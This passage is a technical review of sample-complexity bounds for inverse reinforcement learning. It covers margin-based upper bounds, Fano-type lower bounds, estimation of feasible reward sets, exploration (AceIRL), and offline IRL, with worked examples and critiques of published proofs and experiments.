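It remains to bound g, one column of M at a time. Column j lists the expected discounted visits to state j from each possible next state. Multiplying it by P̂ₐ(i) gives the average of this quantity over the m sampled next states, and multiplying it by Pₐ(i) gives the expectation. Each entry of (P̂ₐ − Pₐ)M is thus the error of an ordinary sample average, whose terms lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the error exceeds g with probability at most 2exp(−2mg²(1 − γ)²). The learner needs g ≤ β(1 − γ)/4 for all n²|A| entries, and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

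m ≥ 8 ln(2n²|A|/δ)/(β²(1 − γ)⁴)

for each state–action pair. The learner does not need to know M, which plays a part only in the proof.

The number of samples per pair now depends on n only through a logarithm. For fixed β, γ and |A|, the total over all n|A| pairs grows as n log n, compared with at least n³ in Theorem 5.2. The new bound is also less than half of what the sparse analysis gives with a simulator, even for d = 1, so assuming sparsity no longer lowers the bound.

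The saving depends on n and γ. With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, Komanduru and Honorio's error analysis requires about 22,000 times as many simulator calls as the column-by-column bound. In the n-state version of the two-state example, β stays at 0.8 for any n. For that example with 100 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, Theorem 5.2 requires about 39 billion runs per action, while the column-by-column bound requires about 544,000 simulator calls in total.

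When β falls as 1/n, the new total is of order n³|A| up to logarithms. This is probably still too high if every transition probability is of order 1/n, because each column of M then has one large entry that the samples rarely hit, and the average varies less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and reduces the total to order n²|A| for the same β.

### What the bounds require in the two-state example

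In the two-state example, actions 1 and 2 lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The first step of a run uses action 1, so it reaches state 2 only one time in ten, and α = 0.1. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, Theorem 5.2 gives

m ≥ (64/(0.1 × 0.64)) × 6² × ln 320 ≈ 208,000

runs for each action, or about 415,000 in all. Choosing the first action at random would raise α to 0.5 and cut the number by a factor of five. The column-by-column bound requires 1,154 samples for each of the four state–action pairs, about 4,600 in all.

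With only two states, one can also calculate the answer directly. Every estimated advantage vector is a multiple of (1, −1), and the multiple is positive if action 1 led to state 1 more often than action 2 did. If the multiple is positive in both states, the program returns a reward that favours state 1, which is correct. Otherwise it returns a wrong reward or none. The expected difference between the two frequencies is 0.8, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed difference is zero or negative by exp(−0.64m) in each state. By this bound, six samples per pair are enough, or 24 in all. Using exact binomial probabilities instead reduces the requirement to three per pair, or 12 in all, with a success probability of about 97%.

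| Calculation for the two-state example | Samples in all, γ = 0.5 | Samples in all, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.2, one starting state | 415,000 | 416 million |
| Same error analysis, with a simulator | 36,500 | 36.6 million |
| Column-by-column bound, with a simulator | 4,600 | 2.9 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality on the sign alone | 24 | 24 |
| Exact binomial probabilities | 12 | 12 |

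Changing γ in this example leaves β at 0.8 and does not affect the direct calculation. It changes the length of the estimated advantage vectors but never their sign. The general bounds still grow about a thousandfold, or 625-fold in the column-by-column case, because they require every entry of the vectors to be accurate.

The direct calculation looks better in this small example than it would in a larger one, because only one comparison per state matters. With many states, a valid reward has to satisfy many different inequalities at once, and a correct sign in each estimated vector is no longer enough. Even so, the gap between 12 and 415,000 samples shows that Theorem 5.2 is a poor guide to how many samples a particular problem needs.

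The dependence on β, by contrast, also appears in the direct calculation with Hoeffding's inequality. In the version with nearly identical actions, where the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, this calculation requires about 9,200 samples per pair. Before rounding, the requirement increases 1,600-fold, as does 1/β². A learner needs thousands of observations to tell 0.51 from 0.49, whatever method it uses.

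### Checking a reward after the fact

None of these sample sizes is any use for planning if the learner doesn't know β. Komanduru and Honorio offer a check that it can make afterwards. The second half of their proof shows that R̂ is valid whenever ε‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1, and both quantities are within reach. The norm comes from the solved program, and inverting the sample-size formulas gives an upper limit on ε that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

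ε = 2√((4/(αm)) ln(4n|A|/δ)) · ((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²

The paper cautiously requires ‖R̂‖₁ to be much smaller than 1/ε, but its inequality only needs ‖R̂‖₁ to be at most 1/ε. The formula still contains α, which a learner without a simulator would have to estimate or bound.

For a learner with a simulator, the column-by-column argument gives a smaller limit without α:

ε = (2/(1 − γ)²)√(ln(2n²|A|/δ)/(2m))

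In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, this is about 0.68 after 400 samples per pair, so any reward with a norm up to 1.47 passes the check. The recovered reward typically has a norm near 1.25, so the learner can stop with roughly a third of the 1,154 samples per pair that the advance guarantee requires. The check tends to pass once ε falls to about β, whereas the advance guarantee requires ε to fall to β/2.

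A learner that repeats the check as data come in has to divide δ among the attempts. Otherwise, the probability of accepting an invalid reward on at least one attempt may exceed δ. A reward that fails the check may still be valid.

One of the reviews NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper asked whether the analysis could extend to more widely used methods, such as maximum-entropy IRL. The sample-size theorem does not extend to them, because its proof relies on R̂ having the smallest possible norm. However, the check works for a reward from any algorithm, because the bound on ε covers all rewards at once. To apply it, one finds the reward's smallest product with an estimated advantage vector and divides by the reward's L1 norm. If the result is at least ε, the expert's policy is optimal for that reward under the true transitions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

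### The 2019 experiments

Komanduru and Honorio tested their program on the random problems with 5, 7 and 10 states and β of about 0.0032, each with as many actions as states. They generated the transition probabilities in two ways. In one, each row was a uniformly random probability distribution. In the other, each action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability. Each experiment used 30 problems for 5 or 7 states and 20 for 10 states.

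For each problem, they estimated the transitions from sampled trajectories and gave the same estimates to their own support vector program and to Ng and Russell's program. A trial counted as a success if the recovered reward satisfied every inequality F(i, a)R̂ ≥ 0 under the true transitions. The support vector program reached almost 100% success as the number of samples grew, while Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often.

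The constraints probably explain most of the difference. Ng and Russell require the estimated products to be at least 0, and the solution of a linear program usually lies where several constraints hold with equality. When an estimated product is exactly 0, even a tiny error can make the true product negative. Komanduru and Honorio's constraints keep every estimated product at 1 or more, so a true product can be negative only if its estimate is off by more than 1.

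The conference paper adds three methods on the 7-state problems: Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, Bayesian IRL with a Laplacian prior, and Gaussian process IRL. These also did worse, but the test is less suited to their aims. Apprenticeship learning tries to match the value of the expert's policy and can succeed while violating some of the inequalities. Gaussian process IRL belongs to a family of methods based on a different decision model, and Komanduru and Honorio acknowledge that such methods may not make the expert's policy exactly optimal even with the true transitions. The test counts a single violation as failure, however small the difference in value, and a problem with 10 states and 10 actions has 90 inequalities.

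The paper presents the results as agreeing with the theorem, since success approached 100% "shortly after the sufficient number of samples". But the success rate should already be high at a sufficient number of samples. The comparison most likely uses n² ln(n|A|)/β² without the constants, which is about 19 million for 7 states. With the constants, δ = 0.05 and the best possible α of 1/7, Theorem 5.2 requires about 1.4 billion runs per action. If the comparison does leave out the constants, the experiments show that the program works with far fewer samples than the theorem requires, but they give little evidence about whether the formula grows at the right rate.

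The choice of settings further limits what the experiments can show. The number of states enters the theorem through (n − 1)γ + 1, and with γ = 0.1 the square of this factor rises only 1.8-fold between 5 and 10 states, whereas n² would rise fourfold. The low discount factor also keeps 1/(1 − γ)⁴ at about 1.5. At γ = 0.9 and the same β, the theorem would require about 105,000 times as many samples for 7 states. All the 2019 experiments used the same β, so they could not test the 1/β² dependence either. Komanduru and Honorio added a case with β of about 0.0056 in 2021, when they were testing a lower bound. Even 30 successes in 30 trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of 90%.

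Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the three experiments were small and similar, and asked for larger, more realistic tasks such as grid worlds, Atari games or navigation. Grid worlds would have been an awkward test because moves into walls can duplicate each other, which can make β zero, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for any number of samples.

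## How many samples are unavoidable?

Showing that a problem is hard takes a lower bound, which holds for every method. An upper bound can be far larger than necessary. In the two-state example, Theorem 5.2 required 415,000 samples, but 12 were enough. In 2021, Komanduru and Honorio proved a lower bound of order n log n for IRL, and in 2023 Metelli and colleagues knew of no other.

### Fano's inequality

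Suppose someone picks one of M problems at random, draws samples from it and gives them to a learner, who must name the problem. The learner starts with an uncertainty of ln M. The samples remove some of it, and the expected amount they remove is the mutual information I. Fano's inequality states that

P(wrong answer) ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M.

With 1,024 problems, the uncertainty is 10 bits. In bits, the ln 2 in the formula becomes 1, so a learner needs at least 4 bits of information to be right at least half the time. If each sample supplies at most 0.01 bits, the learner needs at least 400 samples. This holds for any algorithm, because processing the samples cannot add information about which problem they came from.

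To use Fano's inequality, one has to turn an estimation task into the task of identifying which of several problems produced the samples. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call the choice of problems "somewhat of an art" because it has to balance conflicting goals. There should be many problems, and their samples should look alike, but the problems must differ enough that a good answer to one is a bad answer to the others. Otherwise, a learner could succeed without knowing which problem it faced.

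The information I is at most the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data that any two of the problems generate. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour the true problem over the other. Between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 and one that lands heads with probability 0.49, the divergence is about 0.0008 per toss. It grows with the square of the difference in probability when that difference is small, which is why 1/β² appears in lower bounds as well as upper ones.

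### A family of problems with disjoint answers

All the problems in Komanduru and Honorio's family have n states and two actions. The expert takes action 1 everywhere, and action 1 leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. Only the transitions under action 2 differ between problems. Since all rows of P₁ are the same, the advantage vectors reduce to

F(i, 2) = P₁(i) − P₂(i)

for any discount factor. One can therefore choose the advantage vectors directly by choosing where action 2 leads. Komanduru and Honorio give them all the same length, written r here.

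In each problem, the valid rewards form a cone, and each advantage vector is perpendicular to one of its walls. The proof requires many such cones that do not overlap. The paper builds them from a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere in which any two are at least an angle θ apart. The sphere is centred at the origin of the (n − 1)-dimensional space of vectors whose entries sum to zero. The points are the corners of a polytope, and each facet spans a cone from the origin that meets the other cones only at its walls.

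Each facet defines one problem. Its cone has n − 1 walls, which give the advantage vectors for n − 1 states, and the last state reuses one of them. The problem's reward points towards the centre of the facet. A reward strictly inside one cone lies outside all the others, so a learner who finds a reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one has also identified the problem. The paper illustrates this with 12 points that form an icosahedron, which corresponds to four states and 20 problems, one for each triangular face.

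For the number of points, Komanduru and Honorio use a result that Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018), in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, attribute to Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner. In n − 1 dimensions, a code of angle θ can have at least about

√(2π(n − 1)) cos θ / sinⁿ⁻² θ

points, and a polytope with N corners then has at least (n − 2)N − (n − 1)(n − 3) facets, according to the paper. This last formula is slightly wrong. It gives 21 facets for the icosahedron, and the last term should be n(n − 3). The error hardly matters, because N grows exponentially with n at any fixed acute angle.

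### From limited information to n log n

Each row of P₂ is at a distance r from the uniform row, so the corresponding rows of two problems are at most 2r apart, and none of their entries is below 1/n − r. The KL divergence for one transition is therefore at most

½ (2r)² / (1/n − r) = 2r²n/(1 − nr).

A trajectory of m states has m − 1 transitions. Its starting state is uniformly random in every problem, so it reveals nothing. Putting this into Fano's inequality gives, for M problems,

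P(wrong answer) ≥ 1 − [(m − 1) · 2r²n/(1 − nr) + ln 2] / ln M.

Although the family can be exponentially large, the two corollaries that give the paper's headline results use only n problems. They come from the smallest possible polytope, a simplex with n corners and n facets. With r = 1/√(2n(n − 1)), the probability of a wrong answer is at least one half whenever

m ≤ (n − 1)(½ ln n − ln 2)(1 − √(n/(2(n − 1)))) + 1.

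This is the bound of order n log n. The paper writes it as O(n log n), but the notation for a lower bound should be Ω. The constant is small, about 0.15 for large n. The formula gives about 47 samples for 100 states and 808 for 1,000. For 7 states it gives 1.4, which is less than one full transition, and for four or fewer it gives no bound.

The other corollary leaves β free and sets r = √(n − 2)β, the smallest length the paper's margin formula allows. The learner then fails at least half the time if

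m ≤ (½ ln n − ln 2)(1 − n√(n − 2)β)/(2n(n − 2)β²) + 1,

which is of order log n/(n²β²) as long as β is small enough for the problems to exist.

A larger family does not necessarily give a stronger bound, because its cones are narrower. With 100 states and a code with an angle of 60°, the counting formula gives more than a billion problems, which raises the uncertainty from 4.6 to about 21. But to keep the same margin in such narrow cones, the paper's formula requires r² to be 10,000 times larger. Each transition then provides far more information, which outweighs the extra uncertainty. The argument for large families is also weaker because the margin proof assumes that every facet is at least as thick as a regular one, when a facet with long edges can be nearly flat.

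### One bad state among n

The paper doesn't specify how the corners of the simplex correspond to the states, but the n problems look simple if each corner is matched with a state. Problem i then has one bad state, state i, which the learner must find. In every state, action 2 is slightly more likely than action 1 to lead to the bad state and slightly less likely to lead to some other state. In the n log n bound, action 2 raises the probability of reaching the bad state from 1/n to about 1.5/n. The expert's policy is optimal if no state has a lower reward than state i, and it is the only optimal policy if every other state has a strictly higher reward than state i.

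In this version, a learner who accepts ties needs almost no data. A reward of 1 in some state k and 0 elsewhere makes the expert's policy optimal in every problem except the one where k is the bad state, so choosing k without any data succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n. The lower bound holds only for learners who must make the expert's policy the only optimal one. Theorem 5.2 guarantees only that no deviation does better, although Komanduru and Honorio's general version also covers strict optimality with slightly more samples.

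The bad-state version also shows that the margin formula is wrong. For the simplex, the formula gives a cosine of √(n/(n − 2)) for the angle between the reward and an advantage vector, which is above 1. The correct value is √(n/(2(n − 1))), or about 0.71. The proof uses the distance from a corner to the opposite side of its facet instead of the distance to the wall of the cone, which contains that side and can be closer. Correcting this error alone would roughly halve the constant in the bound that contains β, without changing the bound's order.

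But with the corners lined up, the margin is much better than the formula suggests. A reward of −1 in the bad state and 0 elsewhere has a product of r/√2 with every advantage vector. No reward of L1 norm 1 can do better, because r/√2 is also the largest entry of each vector. So β = r/√2, where the paper has r/√(n − 2). Putting r = √2β into Fano's inequality gives failure at least half the time for

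m ≤ (½ ln n − ln 2)(1 − √2nβ)/(4nβ²) + 1.

This bound, worked out here, is of order log n/(nβ²), a factor n above the published one.

A proof that uses only these n problems cannot give a lower bound that grows faster than n log n. A learner who knows the family can take action 2 repeatedly, count how often it leads to each state and name the most frequent one. A standard tail bound (also calculated here) shows that about 20n ln(n/δ) transitions are enough for this to succeed with probability 1 − δ.

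### How far apart the bounds are

The abstracts of the two papers give n² log(n|A|) as sufficient and n log n as necessary, which looks like a gap of a factor n. The upper bound in that comparison treats β as a constant, however, while the lower bound ties β to n. In the paper's formula, the n log n result requires

β = 1/√(2n(n − 1)(n − 2)),

or roughly 0.7n^(−3/2). For this β, the factor 1/β² in Theorem 5.2 grows as n³, so the theorem requires on the order of n⁵ log n samples even if α, the probability of reaching each state in one step, stays constant. It can't stay constant here. The expert's action leads to every state with probability 1/n, so α = 1/n and the requirement becomes n⁶ log n. The gap is then a factor of n⁵.

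Part of that gap comes from the paper's low estimate of β. In the bad-state version, the margin is about 1/(2n), which removes one factor of n. The column-by-column bounds remove more:

| Samples for the n bad-state problems, γ fixed | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | n log n |
| Counting landings, for a learner who knows the family | n log n |
| Column-by-column bound with Bernstein's inequality | n² log n |
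| Column-by-column bound with Hoeffding's inequality | n³ log n |
| Theorem 5.2 with α = 1/n | n⁵ log n |

The best upper bound in the table is a factor of n above the lower bound, but it isn't the published bound. The n² log n in the table comes from sampling n states about n log n times each, and it includes the dependence on β. The n² in the 2019 abstract has a different origin.

The 2021 lower bound does not cover problems whose margin β does not shrink as n grows. The rows of P₂ must remain probability distributions, so neither r nor β can be much larger than 1/n. The n-state version of the two-state example has β = 0.8 for every n, which is far outside this range. The bound also doesn't depend on the discount factor γ or the number of actions, because the family used to prove it has identical rows in P₁ and only two actions. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the steep growth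 with γ in Theorem 5.2 is unavoidable.

### The 7-state test case

For the 2019 test problems with 7 states and 7 actions, where β is about 0.0032, the corollary that contains β gives

(0.280 × 0.950)/(70 × 0.0032²) + 1 ≈ 370 samples.

With δ = 0.05 and α = 1/7, Theorem 5.2 requires 1.4 billion runs for each action, which is almost four million times as many. The total for all seven actions is nearly 10 billion.

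The comparison is slightly unfair because the figure of 370 samples is for a failure probability of one half, while the theorem allows only 5%. Using 5% in Fano's inequality too raises the lower bound to about 1,530. A smaller δ wouldn't raise it much further, since Fano's inequality does not reproduce the ln(1/δ) growth of the upper bounds. The bad-state version gives about 950 samples at a failure probability of one half, so the error in the margin formula does not undermine the figure of 370. The column-by-column bound reduces the upper bound to about 560 million simulator calls, which is still more than a hundred thousand times the lower bound.

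### The simulations

Komanduru and Honorio marked the lower bound on a plot of success rates for this test case. The plot covers their support vector program and the four other IRL methods from the 2019 conference paper. At sample sizes below or close to the bound, every method succeeded less than half the time, a performance they call "abysmal". Success rates began to rise only at sample sizes well above the bound.

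Another experiment compared only the support vector program and Ng and Russell's program, at β of about 0.0056. These problems had 5 states and 5 actions according to the text, but 7 of each according to the plot's caption. The discrepancy barely changes the bound, which is about 114 samples for 5 states and 117 for 7.

The paper presents the results as support for its bound of order log n/(n²β²), but they are weak evidence because a bound ten times lower would have passed the same test. In the 7-state case, 370 samples spread over 49 state–action pairs come to fewer than eight per pair. With so few samples, no method could estimate the probabilities of seven possible next states well enough to satisfy 42 inequalities with margins of a few thousandths.

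The test problems also had randomly generated transitions, while the lower bound concerns a special family of problems with two actions. The bound guarantees only that some problem with the given n and β is hard, so it would still hold if a method had succeeded on the random problems with 100 samples. A direct test would run the methods on the n constructed problems and check whether the number of samples they need grows as n log n. The simulations used only one or two sizes, so they can't show how the required number of samples grows.

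The experiments do give a rough estimate of how many samples random problems need. The support vector program came close to 100% success with most likely a little over 19 million samples. This is about 50,000 times the lower bound and about 1/75 of what Theorem 5.2 requires for each action. For these problems, the true requirement therefore seems closer in ratio terms to the upper bound than to the lower bound, at least for this method.

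### What the learner does not know

All the problems in the family have the same expert policy and the same transitions under the expert's action, so demonstrations would look the same in every problem. The learner only needs to find out about the action the expert never takes. The n log n bound is therefore on the number of samples needed to explore the environment, not the number of demonstrations.

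If the learner picks its actions at random, as in the 2019 experiments, only about half its transitions in the two-action family are informative. Komanduru and Honorio note that their bound on the information still holds when actions are random, but it does not account for this loss, which would double the required number of transitions. A simulator that can start in any state would not let the learner avoid the bound, since the limit on information per transition is the same in every state.

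Metelli and colleagues criticise the result for covering only the identification of a reward within a finite set. But a lower bound for these n problems also applies to the full class, because a learner who can handle every problem must be able to handle these n. Metelli and colleagues use Fano's inequality with a finite set in their own proof. Their more important objection is that the result concerns recovering one valid reward, which is a weaker goal than estimating all of them. They also describe the bound as a number of trajectories, but m in the theorem is the number of states in a single trajectory. Counting whole trajectories would make the requirement look much larger than it is.

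Later work has mostly changed the target or the data instead of tightening the 2021 bound. Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound for estimating the feasible reward set, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adapts their proof to a learner who also observes less skilled experts. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reverses what is known and unknown, so the learner has access to the environment and must infer the reward from demonstrations by an entropy-regularized expert. Its lower bound is on the number of demonstrations and requires no margin β.

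## What does it cost to estimate every compatible reward instead of one?

The sample sizes above are enough to find one valid reward, and they grow without limit as the margin β approaches zero. They also apply only to rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, finding a valid one requires no exploration. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse RL* that rewarding the expert's own actions is enough.

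Such a reward only restates the policy, so researchers who allow action-dependent rewards have mostly tried to estimate the whole feasible reward set. This requires no margin, because the learner only has to get close to the true set, and small errors in the estimated transitions change that set only slightly.

### The feasible set in one formula

Let V(i) be the value of the expert's policy in state i. The policy is optimal exactly when the expert's action has a Q-value of V(i) and every other action a has a Q-value of V(i) − ζ(i, a), for some penalty ζ(i, a) ≥ 0. Since Q(i, a) = R(i, a) + γPₐ(i)V, the reward must be

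R(i, a) = V(i) − γPₐ(i)V − ζ(i, a),

with ζ = 0 for the expert's action. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, proved that every V and every non-negative ζ give a feasible reward, and that there are no others. The first two terms are potential shaping with Φ = V. A feasible reward is therefore a penalty for deviating from the expert, plus shaping.

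V has n free entries and ζ has n(|A| − 1), for a total of n|A|, which is also the number of entries in the reward. The set of compatible rewards therefore has full dimension for every expert policy. If rewards depend only on the state, however, some expert policies are compatible only with constant rewards.

In the two-state example, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, action 2 does so with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.5. With V = (1, 0) and no penalties, action 1 has reward 0.55 in state 1 and −0.45 in state 2, while action 2 has reward 0.95 and −0.05. Action 2's immediate reward is 0.4 higher, but its discounted future value is 0.4 lower, so the agent is indifferent. A penalty of 0.4 on action 2 makes its reward equal to action 1's in each state, so the reward depends only on the state.

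### When two sets are close

The learner computes an estimated set T̂ from estimated transitions and compares it with the true set T. Let d(R, R̂) be the largest difference between any two corresponding entries of two rewards. The Hausdorff distance between the sets is then

max{ max over R in T of min over R̂ in T̂ of d(R, R̂), max over R̂ in T̂ of min over R in T of d(R, R̂) }.

In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) compare the two halves of a similar criterion to recall and precision. Returning every conceivable reward would give perfect recall because it misses nothing, while returning only the zero reward would give perfect precision because it includes nothing wrong.

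Estimation errors have little effect on the reward. If we keep V and ζ fixed and replace the true transitions in the formula with the estimated ones, the resulting reward is feasible for the estimated problem and differs from the original by γ(Pₐ(i) − P̂ₐ(i))V. Each entry of this difference depends on the error in a single row of the transition matrix. No matrix inverse appears, unlike in the margin-based analysis, where an error in one row affected the predicted visits at all later steps.

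Metelli and colleagues proved this in 2023 for problems with a horizon of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. The replacement reward may fall slightly outside that range. If it differs from the original by at most ρ, dividing it by 1 + ρ returns it to the range and keeps it within 2ρ/(1 + ρ) of the original. When the learner knows which actions the expert uses, ρ is at most H times the largest L1 error in a row of transition probabilities.

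The theorem fails for state-only rewards. In the counterexample, action 1 leads to the first of two states with probability just above one half, action 2 leads to each with probability one half, and the expert takes action 1. The first state must then be worth at least as much as the second. If the estimate of action 1's probability falls just below one half, the inequality reverses, and the distance between the true and estimated sets of compatible rewards is at least 1, however small the error. Action-dependent rewards avoid this jump in distance because a tiny extra reward for action 1 makes up for the difference.

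Allowing a wider class of rewards therefore removes the need for a margin. In the counterexample, β is close to zero, and the set of compatible state-only rewards changes abruptly exactly when the estimation error exceeds β. Similar jumps occur if the reward must stay the same at every step, or if it must give the expert's action a fixed minimum advantage. Metelli and colleagues note that this limits the estimation of restricted sets but does not make state-only rewards unlearnable. The margin-based theorem shows that a learner can find a state-only reward when β is positive.

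### One pair of rewards

Metelli and colleagues (2021) use a simulator that returns both a next state and the expert's action. The learner then uses the reward in a second environment, whose transitions it already knows. This requires the strong assumption that every reward feasible in the first environment is also feasible in the second. The two-door example violates this assumption, since the reward for standing in the corridor explains the expert's choice only until someone moves the treasure. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, because an expert's choice reveals which action is best but not by how much.

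The accuracy requirement is that a given reward from the true set and a given reward from the estimated set each have a counterpart in the other set with nearly the same optimal Q-values. Sampling all state–action pairs equally often achieves this with about γ²n|A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The number of samples is only linear in n because fixing the reward also fixes V. The error (P̂ₐ(i) − Pₐ(i))V is then the error of an ordinary sample average, and its size does not depend on the number of states. For the same reason, the column-by-column bound requires a logarithmic number of samples per state–action pair.

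### Where the extra factor of n comes from

The Hausdorff distance covers all rewards, including the one most affected by the sampling errors. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner draws 10,000 next states. For a fixed V with fifty entries of 1 and fifty of −1, the error in the average is typically about 0.008. An adversary who sees the data can set V to 1 wherever the sample frequency is too high and to −1 wherever it is too low, which raises the error to about 0.08. With n states, the error grows by a factor of √n, so the learner needs n times as many samples to bring it back to its original level.

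Metelli and colleagues showed in 2023 that uniform sampling succeeds with a number of queries of order

H³n|A|(log(1/δ) + n)/ε²,

up to logarithms, when the transitions may change from step to step. They also proved that every method needs this order of samples on some problem. Their proof combines two kinds of problem.

One kind of problem accounts for every term in the bound except the added n. From some state, all actions but one lead to either of two states with probability one half, and the agent then stays there until the end. The remaining action, which the expert never takes, reaches the first of these states slightly more often. The learner must find that action, because a reward for being in the first state is compatible with the expert only if it also penalises that action enough. A reward of 1 per step adds up to as much as H, so a shift of ε/H in a probability changes the total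 by about ε. Detecting such a shift takes order H²/ε² samples. The learner must check |A| actions in n states at H steps, which gives H³n|A|/ε², and the required confidence contributes a factor of log(1/δ). If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples and H³ falls to H².

The other kind accounts for the added n. The expert's action leads to about n states with equal probability, while each other action makes some of these states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with n, so the learner starts with an uncertainty of order n. Each sample reduces this uncertainty by only about ε²/H². By Fano's inequality, the learner therefore needs order nH²/ε² samples for each action in each state at each step.

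Families this large did not strengthen Komanduru and Honorio's bound for a single reward, but they help when the goal is to estimate the whole set. This is because, for any two sufficiently different patterns, some reward is compatible with one but not the other, and the learner must get that reward right too. An example is a reward that is positive in the states where the patterns differ.

If β stays constant as n grows, then by the column-by-column bound, finding one state-only reward takes order n log n simulator calls. Estimating the whole set takes order n², roughly n times as many. If β falls as 1/n, estimating the set takes fewer calls than finding one reward, but only because the set's tolerance ε doesn't have to shrink.

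The query counts are large either way. For 100 states, 5 actions, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound with its constants is about 1.2 trillion queries, and the term with the added n accounts for more than 99% of that.

### Exploring without a simulator

In most environments, a learner can't choose which state to start from. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent standing where four paths meet, each leading to a different object, including a carrot and a treasure. An expert recommends the path to the carrot. The expert may like carrots best, or it may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The agent has to walk the paths to find out which rewards fit the advice.

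AceIRL keeps an uncertainty estimate for the reward of every state, action and step. This uncertainty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, and it is larger early in an episode, when more steps remain. In each round, the algorithm explores with a policy that visits the states and actions where the uncertainty matters most. It stops when the accumulated uncertainty, measured from the starting state, is small enough. A refined version considers only policies that could still be optimal, and its sample complexity bound improves when suboptimal actions are clearly worse. In simulations, AceIRL did significantly better than more naive exploration.

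Lei Zhao, Mengdi Wang and Yu Bai found two problems with this result in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* One is that the proof treats each reward as fixed before the data arrived, although the criterion covers all rewards. Their corrected requirement is of order H⁴n²|A|/ε² episodes, whereas the original was linear in n.

The other problem is that the criterion compares optimal policies but allows the estimated reward to be optimized under the estimated transitions. If V and ζ stay fixed and only the transitions change, the reward changes but the optimal policies don't, since they are the policies that never incur a penalty. The measured error is then zero, so a learner who knows the expert's policy could invent the transitions and still have zero error. In one example, every action leads to state 1 in the true problem and to state 2 in the estimated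 one, and the measured error is still zero.

Zhao and colleagues instead match rewards that share the same V and ζ and compare their values in the true environment. This comparison weights each state by how often a policy visits it, so errors in unreachable states don't affect the result. Under this stricter measure, their exploration algorithm also needs on the order of H⁴n²|A|/ε² episodes. Their lower bound is H³n|A|·min(n, |A|)/ε², which grows at the same rate in n only if there are at least as many actions as states.

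The exploration theorem also applies only to very small errors, below about H⁻⁹(n|A|)⁻⁶. Even with two states, two actions and two steps, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. For 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, it is below 10⁻²⁴. The theorem therefore describes how the number of samples needed grows as the error approaches zero, but gives no guarantee at any accuracy a user would ask for.

### Learning from data someone else collected

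Often the learner can't explore and has only a fixed set of trajectories. It can't collect data from states those trajectories never visit, so every guarantee has to include a condition on coverage.

Zhao and colleagues measure coverage relative to an evaluation policy, the policy under which they compare the true and estimated rewards. For each state, action and step, they divide the probability that the evaluation policy visits that combination by the probability that the data-collecting policy does. They add up these ratios and divide by Hn to get a coefficient C. If the evaluation policy takes an action in a state at a given step in 10% of episodes and the data-collecting policy does so in 0.1%, the ratio is 100. C is infinite if the evaluation policy visits any combination that the data-collecting policy never visits.

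Poor coverage can also make an estimated reward misleading. If chance makes a rarely tried action look too good, an agent trained on that reward will seek the action out. Offline reinforcement learning addresses this with pessimism, which means rating options lower the less data there are about them. Zhao and colleagues lower every estimated reward by an amount that depends on the number of visits, so that with high probability the estimate never exceeds the true reward with the same V and ζ. If the evaluation policy is optimal for the true reward, an agent that optimizes the estimated reward loses at most ε.

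Their method needs on the order of H⁴n²C/ε² episodes in the worst case. For a restricted class of rewards, one factor of n shrinks to the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different value functions. Apart from that factor, the rate resembles that of ordinary offline reinforcement learning, so they conclude that IRL is not much harder.

If all the data come from the expert and the evaluation policy is the expert's, C is at most 1 and H⁴ improves to H³. But the method then subtracts an amount of order H from the reward of every action the expert never took. This penalty is so large that training on the resulting reward comes close to copying the expert.

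In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues instead count a reward as feasible if the expert maximizes the total return from the starting distribution, so it doesn't matter what the expert would do in states it never reaches. They bracket the feasible set between two others because the data leave some transitions undetermined. The inner set contains the rewards feasible under every transition model consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those feasible under at least one such model.

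The coverage condition requires the exploring policy to sometimes take the expert's action in every state the expert visits. Under this condition, the algorithm IRLO estimates both sets with at most order H⁴n|A|(log(1/δ) + n)/ε² exploratory trajectories, up to logarithms and a further factor of log(1/δ), plus enough to see every state-action pair the exploring policy can reach. The number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on ε, because one visit to a state reveals what a deterministic expert does there. It depends on how often the expert reaches its least-visited state. If the expert reaches a state in 1% of episodes, about 300 episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing that state at least once.

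A second algorithm, PIRLO, estimates the sets pessimistically. It builds a confidence region for the transitions and keeps a reward in the inner set only if the expert is optimal under every transition model in that region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set lies between the two estimates, and any reward in the inner one makes the expert exactly optimal, even if the estimate is rough. PIRLO can therefore classify rewards from other algorithms as valid, invalid or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues ran it on highway driving data with interpretable rewards.

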